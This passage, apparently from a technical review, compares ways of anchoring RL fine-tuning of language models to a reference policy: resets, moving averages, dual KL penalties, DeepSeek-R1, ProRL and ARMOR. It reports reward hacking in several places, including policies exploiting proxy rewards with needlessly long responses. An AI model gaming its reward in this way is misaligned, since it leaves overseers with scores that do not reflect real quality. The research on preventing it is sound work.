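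extra loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

P is the probability that two responses from the policy are within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. L is the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance. Suppose the true rewards of neighboring responses differ by at most 0.1, and one pair in ten consists of neighbors whose proxy rewards differ by more than 2. The extra loss is then at least 0.025, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for a reward model that guesses.

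The assumptions fit language poorly. The proof of the second step assumes a smooth proxy reward and continuous actions drawn from a Gaussian with fixed variance, but text is discrete, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by meaning, but changing one digit can make a correct math answer wrong. The bound implies that a proxy with sharp peaks is inaccurate, but a proxy can also be inaccurate in flat regions, and the researchers acknowledge that favoring flat regions could then encourage reward hacking.

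#### What happens within a round

The training curves for Pythia 1B fit this account. Just after each reset, the gradient jumps and the reward climbs quickly. One reason for the jump is that the policy and the reference are then identical, so the KL penalty has no gradient to oppose the reward's. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, as do the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the weights and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. The next round therefore starts from a policy whose responses the reward model scores more accurately.

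So a developer should not reset the reference as soon as the reward stops rising, because the useful flattening comes afterwards. Longer rounds gave a better balance between gold reward and KL from the initial model, up to 400 steps, the longest that Ackermann and colleagues describe. They settled on 200 to save compute.

Curves that fall together don't show that flatness causes accuracy. Stronger evidence comes from controlling the gradient directly. Gradient regularization drops the reference and maximizes

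J(π) − γ ‖∇J(π)‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength. In summarization with Qwen 0.5B, a larger γ gave a lower reward-model loss. With strong regularization the loss even fell below its value at the start of RL, which Ackermann and colleagues never saw with resets or an ordinary KL penalty.

### Mixed results on general instructions

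They next trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives percentage win rates against the dataset's responses, with each method at the best strength found in a search.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| RL without regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
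| Fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization, no reference | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resetting the reference scored slightly higher than keeping it fixed at 0.5B, slightly lower at 1.5B and 3.6 points lower at 3B. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5B model twice more, with new SFT and reward models. Across the three runs, the fixed reference scored 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5, and resets scored 22.3, 27.1 and 42.4. The averages are almost the same, at 30.4 for the fixed reference and 30.6 for resets.

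The pattern across repetitions does not fit the flatness account well. If resets helped mainly by keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, they should help most when the reward model is weak. But resets won only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. Gradient regularization, by contrast, had its clearest advantage with weaker reward models. The results therefore support flatness as a protection against reward hacking better than they support resets as a way to achieve it.

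Short training may have put resets at a disadvantage. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets if each round took the usual 200 steps. Training also stopped early based on the win rate, but the summarization results suggest that resets need extra steps after progress slows.

### A mixture of the original and current policies

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the original model as an anchor and add a moving one. They start from PPO, the RL algorithm behind InstructGPT, which limits each update by clipping changes in the probability of each token. A KL penalty toward the original model adds a second restraint. He and colleagues argue that the two restraints increasingly conflict as the policy moves away from the original model.

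They propose two KL penalties in a single objective. With π_0 for the original model and π_t for the current policy at the start of an update, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β [ α KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

where α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two. (They use the advantage, which differs from r only by a constant for each prompt and leaves the optimum unchanged.) As with the combined reference in the previous section, the two penalties are equivalent to one penalty toward a weighted geometric mean. Both KLs average over responses from π, so log π_0 and log π_t simply add with weights α and 1 − α, which gives the mixture

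π_mix(y) = π_0(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α) / C

Suppose a good response has a probability of 0.1% under the original model and 10% under the current policy. At α = 0.1, the mixture gives it a probability of about 6% before rescaling, so the policy can keep producing it with little penalty.

The exact optimum of one update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α) exp(r(y)/β)

If the current policy is π_0 tilted by exp(c_t r), the next one is π_0 tilted by exp(c_{t+1} r), with

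c_{t+1} = (1 − α) c_t + 1/β

c_t starts at zero and rises toward a limit of 1/(αβ), so repeated updates lead to the same policy as a fixed reference with a penalty of αβ. At α = 0.1, that penalty is a tenth of β. At α = 0, every update resets the reference completely, and c_t grows by 1/β each time without limit. The two-anchor method in offline RL had a similar end point, and in both cases it is unclear how much of any gain comes from a weaker pull toward the original reference.

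#### Results against PPO

The cleanest test changes only the penalty. On a dataset of requests for help, standard PPO beat the original model in 80.9% of comparisons. PPO with the two penalties beat the original model in 90.4% and standard PPO in 60.4%. Without PPO's clipping, the two-penalty version's win rates were 88.4% and 58.5%, respectively. Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge, and it also supplies the rewards in many of He and colleagues' experiments, so these scores partly measure how well training optimized for that model's rewards.

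Their full method, DAR, also replaces RL with weighted cloning. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the next policy learns to imitate them with weights

(π_0(y)/π_t(y))^α exp(A(y)/β)

A is the advantage, measured in standard deviations within the batch. The table gives win rates over the original model, in percent. In the first setup, Qwen2-7B learned from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results. In the second, Qwen2.5-7B learned from Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5.1 judged the results.

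| Task | PPO, first setup | GRPO | DAR | PPO, second setup | GRPO | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 72.9 | 83.0 | 98.3 | 60.7 | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| Helpfulness | 80.6 | 86.9 | 93.2 | 61.7 | 77.7 | 86.5 |
| Harmlessness | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 72.5 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Average | 78.8 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 | 82.6 |

DAR leads PPO by 14 to 18 points on average, but much of that lead may come from the cloning. Two RL versions of the same dual penalty did worse than DAR. One collapsed during training, and the other varied widely between runs.

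With β = 0.05, a value He and colleagues use in their ablations, the cloning weights also come close to discarding the worse responses and cloning the better ones equally. If the first factor is 1, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches their weight cap of 20, and any response more than 0.15 below average gets a weight under 0.05. The original model has modest influence at this setting. If the current policy makes a response e³⁰ times as likely as the original did, α = 0.1 only raises the threshold for full weight from 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations above average.

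He et al. also report that DAR gets more reward than the other methods for a given KL. For DAR, however, they count the weighted sum of the two KLs, not the KL from the original model. A policy with a KL of 30 from the original and 0.1 from its predecessor would count as 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 3.1. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DAR stays closer to the original model for the same reward.

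### What a reset gives up

A fixed reference limits the total distance the policy can travel. The optimum π* scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference itself, so

KL(π* ‖ π_0) ≤ (J(π*) − J(π_0)) / β

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the KL from the original policy can't exceed 10 when the reference stays fixed. If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, the limit after k exact rounds is k times as high. The KL from the original can also grow faster than the sum of the per-round KLs. For a robot policy with Gaussian actions and a fixed standard deviation, moving the mean action by one standard deviation gives a KL of only 0.5 per round. After ten rounds in the same direction, the mean is ten standard deviations from where it began, and the KL from the original is 50.

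Resetting the reference appeals to a developer with a flawed SFT model because it lets the policy move further away from that model, but the trainer has to decide when to reset without seeing the true reward. In the first section's example, if the proxy rates the worthless response highest, one round of training under Anchor B at β = 1 raises that response's share from 60% to 71%. A reset then makes the damaged policy the new reference. By the tenth round, the share is 98% and the average true reward is 0.02.

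Changes that don't affect the reward can also accumulate across resets. In exact training, equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions however many times the reference is reset. But training a real network on one task can also have unintended effects, such as making it worse at translation. A fixed reference keeps penalizing such a change on prompts where it shows up, but after a reset, the penalty discourages moving away from the weakened model. The running average in Elastic Reset counteracts this by restoring some of the original weights each time.

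In an ablation by He and colleagues, lowering α, which weakens the pull toward the original model, improved scores and made responses longer. At α = 0, the penalty no longer included the original model, and the policy began to exploit its reward with needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked the marker that ends a response. At α = 0.1, a small pull toward the original model remained, and DAR was still ahead of the other methods.

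## Resetting or dropping the reference in training for reasoning

When a program checks a mathematics answer or runs code against tests, training has no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, which removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty. A reliable reward also makes long runs worthwhile, and over thousands of steps the policy can move far from its starting point.

In theory, a fixed reference should hardly hinder training. With a pass-or-fail reward, removing all of the reference's failures requires a KL of only log(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate. For a problem that a base model solves 15.6% of the time, this KL is 1.9. At β = 0.001, a typical setting in such training, the penalty would be 0.002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

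But besides picking out the correct answers a model already gives, RL tends to make responses much longer and change their wording throughout. If the KL averages 0.02 per token, a response of 10,000 tokens has a KL of 200, and the same β would give a penalty of 0.2 if the KL is summed over the whole response. Developers of reasoning models have responded by resetting the reference, updating it as a moving average of the policy, or dropping it.

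### The KL term in GRPO

Most of the models in this section learned through GRPO or a variant of it. The policy writes a group of responses to each question, and the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. For each token the policy samples, let w be the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The usual estimate of the KL is

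w − log w − 1

This estimate equals KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual order, when averaged over the policy's own tokens. But as Zhang and Ba point out, differentiating it gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the order in a BC term. GRPO's penalty therefore pushes the policy to keep doing what the reference would do. Because it acts only through tokens the policy samples, in practice it can't bring back behavior the policy has stopped producing.

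The KL penalty is also the only term that moves the policy on some questions, even if β is small. This happens when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, because their advantages are then zero. As the policy masters more questions, the penalty pulls it back toward a fixed reference on those questions. Recipes that discard such questions avoid this.

### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two reasoning models trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. For R1-Zero, the team applied RL directly to the base model, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model's exploration.

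DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with β, the coefficient on the KL penalty, set to 0.001, and the reference was replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which allows 25 replacements before the end. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Guo and colleagues explain that the policy can diverge far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. They don't compare the resets with a fixed reference, so their results don't show how much the resets contributed. The formula for repeated resets makes 26 exact rounds at β = 0.001 equivalent to a single round at about 0.00004. At either value, the exact optimum would almost never give a wrong answer to a question the base model can sometimes answer, so any benefit from the resets must come from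 their effect on the course of training.

They give a separate reason for putting the penalty in the loss. PPO, as used for InstructGPT, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token. The total penalty grows with the length of the response, which may discourage the long reasoning that training is supposed to produce.

R1-Zero also kept its base model's fault of mixing English and Chinese within a single response, which Guo and colleagues trace to the languages in the pretraining text. The reward for correct answers didn't depend on the language used, so it didn't discourage the mixing.

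#### Starting from filtered demonstrations

Guo and colleagues wanted the second model, R1, to produce readable reasoning. They sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct, legible ones, and had people and language models rewrite them in a conversational style. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples and then began RL, again with β = 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. To stop the model from mixing languages, they added a reward for the share of words in the target language.

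The table gives scores for R1-Zero at the end of its training and for R1 before and after this first RL stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before RL | R1 after first RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
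| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

After RL, R1 was still behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science but ahead in programming and following instructions. Guo and colleagues conclude that SFT can limit exploration, because people's written solutions often leave out steps such as checking and reconsidering. But we can learn little about the reference from this comparison, because the fine-tuned model was the starting point and presumably also the first reference, and the language reward slightly lowered performance in a separate test.

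The suitable length of a run depends on the reward. In a later RL stage of 1,700 steps, Guo and colleagues used learned reward models for general requests only in the last 400 steps, because they found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### ProRL and the stalled reference

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) tests how long RL can keep improving a small model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output and trains it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run uses a β of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value.

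ProRL reports that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, making updates smaller and smaller. To counter this, it uses a "hard reset", which copies a recent version of the policy into the reference and clears the optimizer's state. In AdamW, that state consists of running averages of past gradients and their squares, which set the size of each update. The resets followed no fixed schedule and were made when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

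Training consisted of eight consecutive runs, and most resets came with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for responses that never ended, or 32 responses per question instead of 16. The first two runs make the cleanest comparison. When Liu, Diao and colleagues extended the first run, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead reset the reference and optimizer and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept rising. This is good evidence that the reset helped in that run, but it doesn't show whether the new reference or the cleared optimizer was responsible.

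The final model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of marker, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic.

NVIDIA's August 2025 post *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a version of ProRL that resets the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL spikes or validation stalls, but keeps the optimizer's state. The model still improved between 2,000 and 3,000 steps, so clearing that state is probably not essential, although NVIDIA had also changed the algorithm and added a length penalty.

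The post is inconsistent about whether the new reference is the current policy or the best checkpoint so far. If validation performance has just fallen, copying the current policy would make the degraded model the anchor.

Some KL spikes may come from how KL is estimated. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 0.01%. On the rare occasion when the policy samples that token, the probability ratio w is 5,000 and GRPO's estimate is about 4,990. Even at β = 0.0001, that token adds 0.5 to the loss before averaging. NVIDIA's second version instead uses half the square of log w, about 36 here, and limits log w to between −10 and 10.

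In a later post, NVIDIA reports that even with resets, ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and the model stagnated or got worse.

#### Resets triggered by distance

A developer can also use the KL to decide when to reset the reference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, took models that reason well in English and trained them to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. They first taught the model to write about 30% of its steps in the new language. They then used RL with a small bonus for correct answers in which the share of such steps passed a threshold, which rose from 10% to 95%.

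Training a model to switch languages moves it far from the reference by design, since nearly every word has to change. Wang and colleagues found that penalizing divergence from the initial model slowed the switch, so they reset the reference whenever the KL loss passed 0.2, with β set to 0.001. On a multilingual mathematics test, their 4-billion-parameter model gave answers that were both correct and in the right language 32.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the next best method. The methods differ in much more than the resets, so this comparison doesn't measure what the resets added.

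This kind of trigger makes sense when the developer knows that the policy should move away from the reference. It doesn't separate useful change from damage, so a policy that had drifted into repetition would pass as easily as one that had learned Thai.

### A moving average as the reference

A moving average avoids the choice of when to reset. In Zhang and Ba's method, introduced in the previous section, the reference keeps a share η of its old weights at each update and takes the rest from the policy. Whether training is stable depends on the gap δ between the policy's weights and the average. In a direction with learning rate α, reward gradient g and the same c as before (the learning rate times β times the model's sensitivity), each step changes the gap to

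δ ← (η − c) δ + α g

If c is at most η, the gap moves smoothly toward a limit of αg/(1 − η + c). If c is between η and 1 + η, the gap oscillates around that limit but still settles. If c is above 1 + η, the oscillations grow. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.001, the policy settles about 91 unpenalized steps ahead of its reference, and both keep moving. With a fixed reference, the policy would stop 1,000 such steps away.

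The condition seems easy to meet with ordinary settings. At ProRL's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and β of 0.0001, the sensitivity would have to reach about 10 billion to violate the condition. But the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and a gradient that hardly changes, so it doesn't cover optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the update for each weight.

#### Separating the average from the estimator

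Zhang and Ba also changed how they estimate the KL. An exact calculation at each position would compare the two networks' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, which takes too much memory. Their top-k estimator does the exact calculation for a small number of likely tokens, usually 32, and samples one more to represent the rest.

They tested both changes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. The table gives average percentage scores over seven sets of questions. Every row below ordinary GRPO uses the moving average.

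| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.9 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2 |
| GRPO, moving average | 34.8 |
| Top-k estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 36.4 |
| The same, with a term that favors less likely tokens | 42.5 |
| Top-k estimate of KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 42.3 |

The moving average accounts for 3.6 points of the 11.1-point gain in the last row, and the new estimator for the other 7.5. Since GRPO's usual estimate already has the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the 7.5 points probably come from a better estimate of nearly the same gradient. The top-k version uses the reference's most likely tokens, so it can help keep a token likely even when the policy didn't sample it.

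The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters. The top-k estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref) scored about six points lower and left the policy's output less varied for most of training. The added term closed the gap by moving probability away from the most likely tokens, so the reference may have helped the best runs partly by making their output more varied.

WARP, the earlier method with a moving-average reference, scored only 10.6 on the same task. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its penalty on whole responses, which counts all the divergence after a token against that token. In long reasoning, that adds a lot of noise to each token's signal. On this task, how the penalty was computed mattered more than whether the reference was fixed or moving.

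The mathematics results don't separate the effects of the two changes as clearly. The average over six tests rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and the paper credits the gain to both changes in one place and to the moving average in another. Success within 16 attempts also improved, so the model didn't gain accuracy by giving up variety.

The best setting was η = 0.99 with an update to the average every 10 steps. The reference therefore changes slowly, and after 500 steps the initial weights would still make up about 60% of it. With the top-k estimator, this setting also did better than a fixed reference, so a reference that moves only part of the way can be enough.

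### Training without a reference

DAPO, a popular 2025 variant of GRPO, drops the KL penalty. As Liu, Diao and colleagues summarize the argument, a model that learns long reasoning naturally moves far from where it began, so penalizing that distance works against the training. Dropping the reference also saves computation. In DeepSeek's system, for example, both the reference network and the policy have to process every response.

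The anchor's other purposes, such as keeping the policy's responses varied, don't always require a reference either. Variety matters because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of responses that all get the same reward. DAPO maintains variety by loosening PPO's clipping on increases in a token's probability, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise more. Liu, Diao and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty weighted at 0.0001 and with an adjustable bonus for randomness. Variety collapsed early in training without any of these methods, and each one reduced the problem. The researchers combined the looser clipping with the KL penalty.

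ProRL argues that the case against the KL penalty applies mainly to base models, which have to change a lot before they reason well. Its own starting model was already fine-tuned and could write coherent chains of reasoning that were worth protecting. The argument is plausible, but ProRL didn't test it, because it trained only that one model.

Other evidence doesn't fit a simple division between base and fine-tuned models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with a KL penalty, but frequently reset the reference, which let the policy move further from that model. Zhang and Ba, who experimented with both a base model and a fine-tuned one, report that a small penalty was necessary to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's weights. They don't say how the collapse differed between the two.

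### The best checkpoint as anchor

Checkable rewards don't prevent every kind of overtraining. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on mathematics with DAPO. The reward on training questions kept rising, but accuracy on new questions peaked, at step 140 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and step 70 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and then fell. The same rule scored training and test answers, so a faulty reward did not cause the drop.

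The decline looks like ordinary overfitting. The training set has about 17,000 questions and each step uses 512, so by step 140 the model had seen each question about four times. DeepSeek's much longer run for R1-Zero went through its data only 1.6 times. More questions might have delayed the decline, but Huang and colleagues tried to fix it by changing the anchor.

#### A KL penalty toward the best checkpoint

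They continued training the 7-billion-parameter model from its peak checkpoint, with a KL penalty toward that same checkpoint. The anchor is then the best policy available, so a poor anchor can't explain a bad result. They tried four penalty strengths and tracked accuracy on AIME 2024.

Without a penalty, accuracy started to fall at once. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1, it stayed level. With the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

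Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of good solutions to the order of the two policies in the KL. KL(π ‖ π_ref) penalizes dropping good solutions only slightly, so the policy can narrow to a few shortcuts that the reference also allows. Their measurements partly support this explanation. A stronger penalty sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), but KL(π_ref ‖ π), which rises when the policy drops solutions, fell much more slowly.

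But their main runs used GRPO's usual estimate, whose gradient has the opposite order, as Zhang and Ba showed. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with an estimate whose gradient follows KL(π ‖ π_ref) and got the same pattern, so the order alone can't explain the collapse. A likelier reason is that both estimates use only the policy's own samples, so neither has much effect on solutions the policy no longer writes.

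#### Correct samples from the anchor

Their alternative, ARMOR, removes the penalty and trains on samples from the reference. For each question, it samples up to four responses from the reference and adds one correct response to the policy's own group. If none is correct, ARMOR drops the question from the batch. Generating new reference samples during training increases the computation needed to generate responses by about 25%. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work could reduce this by storing good samples.

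Adding the response works much like filtered cloning. The added response always has a reward of 1, so its advantage depends on how the rest of the group did. Its advantage is 2.6 if two of the 16 responses are correct, including the added one, and 0.26 if 15 are correct. The pull toward the reference is therefore strong on questions that the policy mostly gets wrong and weakens as the policy improves, as the Q-filter's pull did in robot learning.

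ARMOR also changes the clipping. Ordinary clipping limits the new probability of a token in a good response to (1 + ε) times its old one. ARMOR applies the limit to a mixture of the policy and the reference, with a share α for the policy, and the limit becomes

(1 + ε) π_old + ε ((1 − α)/α) π_ref

Suppose a token's probability has fallen to 0.1% under the policy but is still 50% under the reference. With ε = 0.28 and α = 0.9375, the values for the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary clipping would let the probability rise only to 0.13% in one round of updates. ARMOR would let it rise to about 1.1%, so the policy can recover lost behavior much faster.

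The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests at the best checkpoint and after further training with ARMOR, along with the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. QAE is another variant of GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy, ARMOR | 16 attempts, best checkpoint | 16 attempts, ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 | 45.8 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
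| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 | 44.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 | 54.3 | 70.6 | 72.2 |

The gains with DAPO are large. Huang and colleagues chose every checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, one of the three tests, but scores on the other two also improved. The smaller gain with QAE is consistent with their explanation, because QAE sets the advantage of about 80% of responses to zero and often discards the added sample.

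The ablations test the two parts of the method separately. With only the added samples, training stayed stable but leveled off lower. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose above 40% with only the new clipping, compared with 37% at the best checkpoint, and then collapsed. Ordinary clipping with a wider range did not match the mixture, so the benefit doesn't come just from allowing larger updates.

#### How often to move it

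Huang and colleagues also varied how often they reset the reference, which DeepSeek and NVIDIA did not do in a controlled way. With DAPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, resetting every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave a higher peak than never resetting. With QAE, runs with and without resets ended with similar results.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting at every step raised accuracy quickly at first, but accuracy later declined, presumably because a reference that is always one step old offers little protection. Resetting at every step for the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing the reference kept the early gains. Both versions reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.0% at DAPO's best checkpoint. The reference in these tests supplies samples, so the best schedule for a KL penalty could be different.

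Another ARMOR run started from the checkpoint at step 200, after the 7-billion-parameter model had begun to decline. Performance recovered but ended well below that of the run started from the peak. The damaged model was both the starting point and the first reference, so the test can't separate the two effects. It suggests that a developer should keep the best checkpoint and return to it when validation performance falls, instead of resetting the reference to the current policy.
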